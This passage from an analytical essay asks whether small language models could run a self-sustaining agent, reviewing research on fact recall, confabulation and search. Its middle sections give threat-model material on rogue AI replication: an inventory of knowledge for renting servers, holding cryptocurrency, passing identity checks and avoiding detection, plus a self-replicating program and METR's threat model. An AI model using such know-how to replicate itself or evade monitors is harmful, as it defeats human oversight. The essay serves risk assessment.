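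The result also held in an outside check by Sturb and LawrenceC. They repeated the first version's analysis, adjusting for each model's developer and family, including and excluding the reasoning variants, and treating negative scores both ways. The trend always stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. They point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so the finding limits the law's scope without refuting it. They also doubt the law itself, partly because the evidence for it relies on tiny models that its proponents trained themselves.

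Other benchmarks show the same contrast. Bojie Li collected developers' published scores and estimated how fast each benchmark improves when model size stays the same:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Open-weight models | Gain per month at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, with much reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions across many subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
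| MMLU | Exam questions across many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it is useful because OpenAI wrote the questions, so they do not share the flaws of Bojie Li's.

His explanation is that developers can find ways to store skills in fewer bits, whereas an arbitrary fact always takes up the same number. That is probably part of the reason, but the trend would also be flat if developers kept training on a similar mix of web text, in which obscure facts remain rare, so it does not show that small models have run out of room for facts.

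Reasoning before answering helps little. Bojie Li tested 30 models both with and without a reasoning step, which added 2.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. The benefit was greatest in tiers 3 and 4 and vanished in tier 7. Reasoning seems to help a model find facts it has already stored.

### Famous subjects and rare details

It is well established that models recall rare facts less reliably. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model answers a question more accurately when more of its training documents mention the subject. Mallen and colleagues found the same year that models reliably recall facts only about popular subjects and need retrieval for the rest.

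However, models can fail to recall details of even popular subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about their founding years. For subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47%. For those with pages in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame improves recall of names, which appear in every mention of a subject, much more than recall of founding years, which appear in few.

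Recall also depends on where people usually state a fact. Models know the founding years of journals about 20 points better than the journals' fame would predict, probably because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. They know the founding years of towns 31 points worse than fame would predict, because these typically appear only in the history section of a single page. An agent might likewise know a large hosting company's name and products but not its rules for new accounts.

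Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "Energy", with 8.6 million publications, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier, and another model judged whether it was relevant. They multiplied the two results to get a quality score, which runs from 0 for an invented or irrelevant reference to 1 for a fully correct and relevant one.

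They fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, none of them mixtures of experts:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*P* is the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues do not state its unit, but the coefficients give sensible results only if it is in billions. *S* is the number of publications on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and is a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest at a quality of 0.5, so extra size or frequency helps most there and less near 0 or 1.

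Take a 27-billion-parameter model and the topic "Mobile banking", with 17,971 publications. The logarithm of 27 is 1.43, which contributes 2.12. The logarithm of 17,971 is 4.25, which contributes 1.96. Subtracting 5.19 leaves −1.11, and σ(−1.11) is 0.25. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives:

| Topic | Publications | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
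| Economics | 767,282 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Mobile banking | 17,971 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Model size matters much more than topic frequency in this formula. A 4-billion-parameter model needs a topic with 470 times as many publications to do as well as a 27-billion-parameter model. To reach a quality of 0.5, the larger model needs a topic with about 4.8 million publications, while the smaller one would need more than two billion, far more than any topic in the test has.

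The formula describes groups of models better than single ones. Its R² is 0.60, with size alone accounting for 42% of the variation and topic frequency adding 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, had 0.05. Scores also rose between some generations and fell between others. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.33, up from 0.22 for Gemma 3 27B, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, down from 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B.

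References are also unusually hard to recall, because several exact details have to be right together. The low scores therefore do not mean that a 4-billion-parameter model would get nine out of ten simple questions about mobile banking wrong. However, each model was free to name any papers, and presumably named those it recalled best. Llama 3.1 8B tended to recall famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806.

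Smith is a co-founder of the company behind the checking service, so he has a financial interest in it. His co-authors tested the service against human judgements without using his ratings, and it agreed with the humans 94% of the time. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so if anything it makes the models look slightly worse than they are.

### Wrong answers and admitted gaps

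When the smallest models could not recall any more real references, they produced text formatted like references. Smith and colleagues could verify only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

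The instructions encouraged this by asking for ten references and no commentary, which left no room for "I don't know". Bojie Li's questions about researchers, by contrast, included an instruction to say so if the model did not know the person. Many small models still confabulated, but others did not. The table shows the tier 5 results in percent. The last column is the remainder, and slightly overstates the refusals because some answers earned half a point.

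| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| Ministral 3B | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Ministral 8B | 9 | 88 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 79 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 74 | 13 |

Size does not determine whether a model confabulates, since two models with 3 billion parameters behave in opposite ways. Training has a large effect. In the three hardest tiers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave a wrong answer to 98 to 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly, while the later GPT-5 mini did so for only 3 to 4% and otherwise gave no answer.

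These tests score single questions, so how confabulation would affect an agent has to be inferred. The main harm is probably that a wrong answer gives the agent no reason to look anything up. Suppose an agent searches only when its model declines to answer, and every search succeeds. It would then answer about 97% of the tier 5 questions correctly with Llama 3.2 3B, but only about 21% with Qwen3.5 27B, which recalls many more facts.

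Real searches sometimes fail, so the gap would be smaller in practice. A harness could also make the agent check every fact, even when the model's confidence was high. That would catch most confabulations, but it would take time and fill the context window with facts the model could already recall.

A wrong answer can also spread, because an agent on a long task writes down what it believes and plans later steps around it. If the agent then copies itself along with its notes, every copy starts with the same mistake. When an agent instead admits that it doesn't know something, it only has to run one search or, at worst, abandon one step.

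Errors that are nearly right are the hardest to catch. About 28% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B were only partly verified, and many of these were real papers with a wrong detail. An agent could similarly recall a real company but get its payment terms wrong. A quick search would confirm that the company exists, and the agent might not check any further.

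## What would a self-sustaining agent have to know?

Small models recall common facts well and obscure ones badly, so what an agent could do from memory depends on which facts it needs. A self-sustaining agent would need operational knowledge, meaning the facts and procedures for obtaining computers and money and keeping software running. Some of this knowledge is covered in thousands of tutorials and has barely changed in twenty years. Other parts apply to only one version of one program, go out of date within months, or have never been made public.

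The table sorts this knowledge by area, based on judgement rather than measurement. The last column lists obstacles that remain however much an agent knows.

| Area | Common and stable | Version-specific or soon outdated | Mostly unwritten | Obstacles other than knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting and configuring machines | Linux administration, remote login, basic networking | Each company's interface, prices and machine types | What makes a company refuse a new customer | An account, a means of payment, spending limits |
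| Serving a model | What the parts are and how they fit together | Software options, drivers, file formats | Quirks of one model on one graphics card | Enough memory |
| Earning money | What kinds of online work exist | Platform rules, going rates | Which work still pays | Skill at the work, and customers |
| Moving money and holding cryptocurrency | How wallets, keys and transactions work | Fees, exchange rates, who accepts what | Little | Having money; for a bank account, a legal identity |
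| Passing identity checks | What kinds of documents companies ask for | Rules of each company and country | How reviewers judge doubtful cases | A real person's documents |
| Avoiding detection | General security practice | What defenders currently watch for | Companies' internal criteria | Defenders who respond |

### Renting a machine and running a model on it

Most rented servers run Linux, and instructions for logging in to one, installing software and restarting a crashed program have been on the web for decades. Even for a model small enough to run on a phone, the training data probably covered these basics thousands of times. Each hosting company also has its own ordering system, with its own names for machine sizes and regions. Tutorials cover the biggest companies in detail, but a small one may have only a single help page.

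Software that changes can be harder for a model to recall correctly than software that is obscure. When developers rename an option, older pages still use the old name, and a model trained on both old and new pages may give whichever name appeared more often.

A self-sustaining agent would have to know how to serve its own model, which means keeping it loaded and able to answer requests. A model's training text dates from before its release, so it usually contains no instructions for running that model. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, needs serving software that supports its repeated layers. An agent built on such a model might know how to run older models without knowing how to run its own.

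An agent can avoid part of this problem by copying a working installation. If it copies its weights, code and runtime environment unchanged to a similar machine, it does not need to know how to set them up. Rented servers are often similar enough for this. Household computers differ in graphics card, memory and operating system, so an agent spreading among them would need to know more about drivers and settings than one that rented identical servers.

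### A self-replicating program without a language model

An agent can rent servers, pay for them and copy itself with very little knowledge if someone has written the steps as code. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe EternalSeedBox, a program with no language model. It shares freely licensed videos from a rented server, pays the rent in Bitcoin and installs copies of itself on other servers.

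Every twelve hours, each copy works through a fixed list of rules. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the richest other copy and lets the lease run out. If it has less than 30 days left, it tries to buy more time. It then makes a new copy if it can afford one, and otherwise does nothing until the next check.

"Can afford" has an exact meaning. The program counts all its money as days of rent and makes a copy only if it would still have

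$$60 \times (1 + c) \text{ days}$$

afterwards. The number *c* stands for caution, and each copy inherits its parent's value with a small random change. At the starting value of 0.5, a parent has to keep 90 days. It gives its copy 30 days of rent and 40% of the money it then has available to pass on. By Dogariu and Pouwelse's simplified calculation, a parent that begins with *R* days of rent ends with 0.6*R* − 6, so it needs at least 160 days before it can reproduce.

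Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program on a single workstation, with a private Bitcoin network and an imitation of the server-rental marketplace. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the program grew to 33 copies within 25 simulated days, and the last copy expired on day 153. With simulated income, about 40 to 80 copies were alive at a time for most of a 510-day run, in which 268 copies started and 190 expired.

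Dogariu and Pouwelse set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all payments. They leave open how the program would earn real money. Each copy would need only €3.27 a day to cover its rent, but a server running a language model would probably cost more, because it would need a graphics card or a lot of memory.

The scripts also contain knowledge about what can go wrong. For example, a program that crashes halfway through ordering a server might pay twice when it restarts. EternalSeedBox therefore records each step before taking it and checks its past transactions before sending money again. An agent without such scripts would have to foresee the problem, find a description of it, or discover it after losing money.

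However, the program cannot adapt by itself. It rents from only one marketplace, so a change in that company's ordering system could stop every copy from reproducing. Each copy also checks the developers' code repository every minute and installs whatever it finds, which is how the developers fixed bugs during development. A person also has to set up the first server and its funding. To do without these people, an agent would need enough knowledge and skill to notice a changed interface and rewrite its own scripts.

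### Earning and holding money

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making transactions and repeating failed attempts. An agent running on household computers without paying for them would avoid most of the server bill, but the owners could switch it off at any time.

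The evidence that agents can meet this condition is weak. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent had cost the same, it would have made a profit of about $32. But the earnings report is a LinkedIn post, and the two figures are for different systems.

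Better evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects in areas such as 3D modelling and architectural design. A leading agent of the time had a success rate of 2.5%, though newer agents may do better. The failures described in the paper were incomplete work and poor quality, and remembering more facts about freelance platforms would not have helped much with either.

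*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that an agent does not have to be good at everything. It could support itself with one narrow kind of work, or earn money only some of the time. This is reasonable, but the agent would still have to find that work. Once someone publishes an easy way to earn money online, others copy it and the returns fall. A method may therefore no longer pay by the time it is common enough on the web for a small model to have learned it.

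Holding cryptocurrency is much easier to learn from the web. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and thousands of pages explain how this works. The basic ideas have changed little since Bitcoin appeared. Fees, exchange rates and the list of businesses that accept cryptocurrency keep changing, but an agent could look these up when it needed them.

The agent's software generates the wallet's secret key at random when it creates the wallet, so no training text could contain it. A model of any size would have to keep the key in a file, and would lose the money if it lost the file. Most Bitcoin payments also involve no company that can reverse a mistake, so an agent that sent money to a confabulated address could not get it back.

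### Identity checks and other obstacles that knowledge does not remove

Banks and many payment companies have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. These "know-your-customer" checks may require a passport, proof of address or a live picture of the applicant's face. An agent that knew every rule about acceptable documents would still have no passport, and more parameters or a search engine would not give it one. To pass the checks, it would need a person's cooperation or have to commit fraud.

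*Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such agents will rely on cryptocurrency for this reason, since a wallet does not require a verified identity. This avoids a bank's identity check, but a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency may still ask who the customer is. Companies differ in how much they check, and they can tighten their rules after trouble with anonymous customers.

The RepliBench tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) include passing identity checks, but AISI warns that all the tasks are simplified versions of real ones. Success may show that an agent understands the process, but a bank could still reject what the agent submits.

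*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, identifies two obstacles in the agents themselves: models lose track of earlier context, and several agents working together make poor joint decisions. A model could have both problems even if it perfectly recalled every hosting company's rules.

To support itself, an agent would also have to do many things in sequence for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judges that scenarios in which people lose control of AI require several capabilities to work together over long periods, which was beyond the systems of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, lists earning or seizing money and computing resources among the capabilities that researchers should track, but still considers current capabilities insufficient for loss of control.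 Neither judgement rules out one small agent supporting itself, which is a much smaller event than people losing control of AI.

### Avoiding detection

Textbooks and public standards describe how organisations protect their computers, and models learn a good deal of this. But companies rarely publish their own criteria for flagging an account, partly because doing so would help the people they want to catch.

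Unlike the rest of the inventory, this knowledge also goes out of date because defenders change their methods in response to people getting past them. Software developers rename options too, but not to confuse anyone. An agent's memory of how a company behaved in its training data may therefore be worse than no memory, if it makes the agent confident.

An agent also can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed it. AISI ran an exercise with autonomous agents on a copy of its own systems and found that detection depended on which monitoring the defender had installed. An agent that doesn't know what a defender uses can't infer from general knowledge whether the defender can see it. It may find out only when an account is closed, and it may not learn the reason.

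### How hard is it to buy computing power?

In a 2024 post called *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined whether agents outside human control could grow into a large population. It found no decisive obstacle.

METR's argument covers revenue, computing power and shutdown. Criminals already make so much money from email fraud against businesses that even a small share of it would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR acknowledged that agents could find it harder to buy hardware because they are not legal persons. But it thought that basic identity checks would probably not stop them, and that ordinary shops sell gaming graphics cards. It also judged that authorities would struggle to find capable agents spread over many small, hidden sites.

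METR found no decisive obstacle to rogue replication, but it gave low priority to a dedicated threshold for it, meaning a level of this ability at which a developer would have to take extra precautions. A rogue agent would have far less hardware than a leading AI company, and a model inside such a company might do more harm with the access it already has. However, if companies agreed to slow down AI development, rogue agents would matter more because the agreement would not bind them.

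METR's argument concerns agents with roughly human-level skills, so it does not directly apply to a model on a gaming PC. It also supports the distinction between knowledge and access. Two of its three parts depend on deceiving people or hiding from them, and both require more than facts.

Some AI safety researchers think that replication requires little skill because most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power. Others doubt this because the agent also has to install and maintain its own software, which takes a decent but not outstanding software engineer. One proponent of the first view accepted this correction but still argued that much more dangerous kinds of AI behaviour, such as expert hacking, require far more skill.

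Comparing agents to people has another problem. Most people who rent a server succeed partly because they have a bank card, a phone number and a legal name. They may know much less about servers than a small language model does. How easy a task is for them is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is for an agent that knows the procedure but has none of these things.

Researchers also disagree about how well governments could block purchases of computing power. Some think that crime is hard to prevent but these purchases are fairly easy to stop, because large ones attract attention. Others argue that even a determined effort would leave gaps, because graphics cards are already spread around the world and sellers' checks vary greatly. The second view is more convincing for small models, because a single gaming card can run one, and buying a gaming card looks like an ordinary purchase.

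Buying computing power may not be the hardest part of replication. In AISI's 2025 tests, leading models did best at simplified tasks for obtaining computing power and money, and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

### How much memory the facts would take up

A rough calculation shows whether a small model would have room for all this. Suppose that an agent needs 100,000 operational facts and that each takes 100 bits. Together they take

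$$100{,}000 \times 100 = 10 \text{ million bits}$$

or 1.25 megabytes. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold at most 8 billion bits. The facts would take up 0.125% of that.

The number of facts is an assumption, as nobody has counted them. It would allow for 100 facts about each of 1,000 companies and programs, which is probably more than one agent would use. A size of 100 bits per fact is also generous, since all six attributes of a person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data take less than half as much. The calculation assumes as well that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and that the weights are stored at 8 bits or more. Changing these assumptions gives the following results for the same model:

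| Assumption changed | Share of the model's capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125% |
| 100 exposures instead of 1,000 | 0.25% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits after training | 0.36% |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the training text junk | 5% |
| 10 million facts instead of 100,000 | 12.5% |

Lu and colleagues' experiments with real company data give a similar answer. At their rate of about 67 parameters per fact, 100,000 facts would take 6.7 million parameters, or 0.17% of the model.

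The calculation shows only that a 4-billion-parameter model would have room for the facts. It does not show that such a model could run a self-sustaining agent, because the figures leave out skills such as programming, reading error messages and planning.

### Why a model with room to spare may still not learn them

A model may not learn a fact even if it has room to store it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on mixtures of ordinary web text and biographies of invented people, varying the proportion of biographies. They then asked the models to complete sentences about each person.

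A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% or less of its training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of four times as many people, answered almost no questions correctly at a 30% share but 80% at a 40% share.

Longer training did not help much. At a 20% share, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still close to zero. It should have had plenty of room, because the facts about the 320,000 people would have filled only around a tenth of its capacity if the invented attributes took about as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

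Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Training rewards a model for predicting all of its text well, so the model uses its capacity for whatever improves its predictions most per bit. Web text always contains more patterns worth learning, and a rare fact improves predictions less than those patterns would in the same space.

This may explain why extra exposures helped much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with junk text. A model gained almost nothing by storing the junk, so the space stayed free, whereas ordinary web text competes for it.

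Small models are at a disadvantage here too. Gu and colleagues found that the share needed rises predictably as models get smaller. The 30% threshold is for a tiny model and one particular set of facts, so a 4-billion-parameter model would need a much smaller share. But real shares are also small. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, and pages about hosting companies' account rules are presumably much rarer.

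The effect varies across the kinds of knowledge in the inventory. Developers want their models to be good at programming, so they have a reason to train them on plenty of code and software documentation, which would also help an agent set up a server. They don't give account rules the same emphasis. A small model could therefore be competent at system administration but poor at judging where it could open an account.

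Developers could easily change this balance. Gu and colleagues improved recall by rewriting facts more compactly, so that each appeared more often in the same amount of text. Leaving some facts out also improved recall, because the remaining ones then appeared often enough for the model to learn them. For the stable part of the inventory, the emphasis of a model's training is thus likely to limit an agent more than the model's total capacity does. Neither emphasis nor capacity can supply current prices, new software options or unpublished account rules, because these were not in the training text.

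## Can a small model find and use facts it does not remember?

To look up a fact it didn't learn in training, a model has to detect that it lacks the fact, write a query that could find it, pick out the right passage from the results, and use that passage correctly.

Small error rates compound over these four steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its lookups. A task that depended on ten lookups would then succeed only about 1.5% of the time, unless the agent noticed its mistakes and tried again.

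### A test with the answer supplied

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tried to isolate the last step by testing five models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions. Half of the questions came from Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, and half came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Each model first answered without passages, and Pandey counted a question as known to that model if its answer was right and unknown otherwise. The models then answered again with passages from a datastore covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. In one condition, an ordinary search program chose the passages. In the other, called oracle retrieval, a program looked for a passage containing the answer and put it first. It found one for 756 of the questions. The 8-billion-parameter model took only a smaller test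 without oracle retrieval, so the main results cover the other four models.

| Parameters | Share of questions known (%) | Unknown, ordinary search: % right | Unknown, oracle: % right | Known, ordinary search: % right | Known, oracle: % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
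| 7 billion | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even when given a passage containing the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 14.6% of the unknown questions correctly. It also got 41.6% of the known questions wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly from memory. The smallest model got every question wrong when given passages, but only 11 questions counted as known to it.

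Whether retrieval helps overall depends on the size of the two groups. For the 7-billion-parameter model with oracle retrieval, the change in accuracy is

$$0.815 \times 14.6 - 0.185 \times 41.6 \approx 4.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

With ordinary search, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3 points, so the model would have done better without searching at all.

Pandey used automatic rules to sort the oracle failures. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer. Pandey concludes that better search engines will not help models of this size much until the models get better at using what they find. Extending the trend suggests that a model may need well over 7 billion parameters to use even half of the passages. If so, a search engine would be nearly useless to an agent running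 on a phone.

### Reasons to doubt the low score

Pandey scored answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. One model replied that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889, and scored zero because the reference answer was "1889". Counting such replies as right raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. There is no corrected figure for the known questions, but exact match probably accounts for some of the 41.6% loss there too, since models tend to write longer answers when given a passage.

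The passages may be a bigger problem. The program accepted any passage that contained the words of the answer, whether or not it answered the question. For example, when the question was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, it could have accepted a passage about Danish football that mentioned Denmark. The datastore held about one in fifty Wikipedia articles, chosen without regard to the questions, so it usually lacked the article about a question's subject. The program still found a match for 76% of the questions.

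Many of these matches are probably chance mentions, and for such a passage the correct response is that it doesn't contain the answer. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental, and found that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of passages made almost no difference. But that check would reveal little if most of the passages had the same flaw.

Splitting the questions this way also makes the harm look larger. Known questions start at 100% by definition, so any change to the prompt can only lower the score. A second run with a reworded prompt and no passages would have shown how many answers change from rewording alone.

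The models date from 2024, and none was specially trained to answer from passages. The four in the main test ran at 4-bit precision, but this probably doesn't explain why passages lowered scores. At 16 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on 200 questions still fell from 24% to 17.5% or less when it received passages from ordinary search.

Some of the distraction is probably real. In a smaller test with ordinary search, Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped. On the 70 or so questions where the search found a passage containing the answer, the model got 26 right without passages and 20 with them. These passages are more likely to be relevant, because the search chose them for their similarity to the question. However, longer answers could account for part of the drop, and six questions is a small difference.

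In other experiments, small models made much better use of what they read. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, took 926 questions that a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, had answered correctly by searching. When they gave the evidence it had found to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model answered 74.7% correctly. The test was easy, because the evidence was short summaries that had already led the larger model to the right answer. But Qwen3-1.7B has only a quarter as many parameters as the model that scored 14.6%.

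A second comparison uses Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models Pandey tested. With oracle retrieval, its accuracy works out at about 18% across known and unknown questions combined. *ORBIT* (Thakur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for search agents that other teams built by training the same model further. The best, InfoSeeker-3B, got 41.7% on Natural Questions and 44.6% on HotpotQA, also by exact match. It had to find the passages itself, but it could search all of Wikipedia several times.

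Pandey's figures are therefore a reason not to paste loosely related passages into an untrained model's prompt, but they don't show that small models can't read.

### Guessing instead of searching

Liu and colleagues found that small models searched less than large ones, even though they remember less. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on questions that require several facts, and let each model choose how many times to search Wikipedia, up to a limit. On HotpotQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.72 searches per question and the 32-billion-parameter model 3.02. Their F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer, were 42.3 and 60.3.

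One question was which country the director of *The Great Silence* was born in. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered "Italy". The small model wrote that it needed to search for the director but never did. Instead, it named the wrong director, Sergio Leone, then named Corbucci and concluded that his name sounded Spanish.

Formatting errors were another cause. A harness runs a search only when the model writes its request in an exact format, and the small model often wrote about searching in ordinary sentences instead.

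One remedy is to train the small model to imitate a large one. Liu and colleagues collected Qwen3-32B's attempts at 18,000 questions and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the successful ones. Its score rose only to 47.9, and it still searched just 1.89 times per question. The large model sometimes skips a search because it remembers the fact, and a small model that imitates it learns to skip the search without remembering the fact.

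The researchers examined 66 questions that the large model had answered correctly and the small model that imitated it had not. In 33 cases, the small model had relied on a false memory or discounted what it had found. In 23, it had searched too little or badly. In only 13 had it made reasoning errors. Some cases had more than one cause.

To fix this, they trained the small model only on examples in which every fact came from a search, removing any attempt in which the large model had used its own memory, for instance by writing "I remember". With this "always-search policy", the small model searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6 on HotpotQA. On Bamboogle, another set of questions that combine facts, its score rose from 50.6 to 70.6, close to the large model's 73.1.

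To see whether a model could skip searches for facts it already knew, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from the model's internal state how likely it was to know each answer. They then let the model answer its most confident queries from memory:

| Share of queries answered from memory | Qwen3-32B: points lost | Qwen3-1.7B, trained to search: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 |
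| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

The small model lost accuracy even when it relied on memory only for the facts it seemed surest of. One wrong fact can spoil a whole chain of searches, which is probably why a few wrong facts did so much harm. It therefore makes sense for a very small model to check everything. The always-search policy added a modest amount of time, taking about 3.1 seconds per question compared with 1.8 without it, although this was on data-centre hardware.

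Always searching did not close the gap between the trained model and the large one on harder questions. On FRAMES, the trained model scored 25.2 and the large one 36.6. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents have to find obscure facts in a fixed collection of web pages, they scored 10.0 and 21.0.

### Small models trained for long searches

Several developers have trained small models on questions that take dozens of searches. A typical question gives clues to its subject instead of naming it. One from Thakur and colleagues asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a phone's messaging app, with further clues about the director, a voice actor and the studio. The film is *The Emoji Movie*, and the answer is 86 minutes. Answers to such questions are hard to find but easy to check once the subject has been identified.

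Two tests are common for these models. BrowseComp has questions of this type with very obscure answers, which agents have to find on the open web. GAIA has practical questions for AI assistants that require several steps and tools.

Developers train models for such tests in two main ways. In imitation, also called distillation, the small model learns to reproduce a larger model's successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the small model tries the tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward.

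Nanbeige4.1-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, had both kinds of training. In *Nanbeige 4.1-3B*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built questions by following chains of relations between Wikipedia subjects, then had agents try to answer them. Another model checked every turn for its logic, tool use and information gained. The researchers either excluded turns that failed this check from the training or penalized the model for them.

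The developers trained the previous version of their model on these examples alone to measure their effect. Its score on the text-only part of GAIA rose from 19.4 to 58.3, and its BrowseComp score rose from 0.8 to 14.4. The finished model, which also had more training in code and reasoning, reached 69.9 and 19.1. Qwen3-32B, which is ten times larger but had no comparable search training, scored 30.2 and 3.2 with the same tools.

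RE-TRAC-4B addresses a problem with long searches, in which an agent loses track of its plans as pages and notes pile up in its context window. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed BrowseComp attempts by three agents built on larger models. In 83 to 93% of these attempts, the agent had planned a line of search that it never followed.

RE-TRAC therefore divides the work into up to eight rounds. After each round, the model writes a structured summary of its best answer so far, the evidence and its sources, and the questions still open. The next round starts with that summary instead of the full record. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to work this way from 104,000 examples produced by GLM-4.7, a 358-billion-parameter model. The method was not enough without this training. Even with the eight rounds, the model scored 2.7 on a sample of BrowseComp questions before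 the training, compared with 30.0 afterwards.

Thakur and colleagues trained ORBIT-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its final answer exactly matched the right one. A third of the training questions were long ones like the film question, and the rest were simpler ones from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When they increased the share of long questions, the average score fell from 46.0 to 43.3. A small model apparently needs practice with easy lookups as well as hard ones.

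The developers measured all the scores in this table themselves. The third column gives the score of the original model or, for Nanbeige, of the previous version.

| Model | Test | Before | After | What read the pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | GAIA, text only | 19.4 | 69.9 | No separate model named |
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | BrowseComp | 0.8 | 19.1 | No separate model named |
| RE-TRAC-4B | GAIA | 24.4 | 70.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
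| RE-TRAC-4B | BrowseComp | 2.7 | 30.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Qwen3-1.7B, always-search | HotpotQA (F1) | 42.3 | 57.6 | Qwen3-32B |
| ORBIT-4B | Average of seven Wikipedia question sets | not given | 49.1 | The model itself |

Developers want high scores, and they choose the tools and settings. An agent that can search the web may also find a copy of the test and its answers. Yang and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many test sets, presumably to prevent this. Zhu and colleagues did not filter their search results.

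However, such problems can't easily explain gains this large. The two teams also got similarly low scores for small models without search training. For example, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 28.3 on GAIA in one team's tests and 24.4 in the other's, and under 3 on BrowseComp in both.

### Help from larger models

A search agent's score can partly reflect another model's work. Web pages are long, so many harnesses pass each page to a second model, which returns a short summary of the parts relevant to the question. The small agent then doesn't have to find the right sentence in a long page, which is much of the third and fourth steps.

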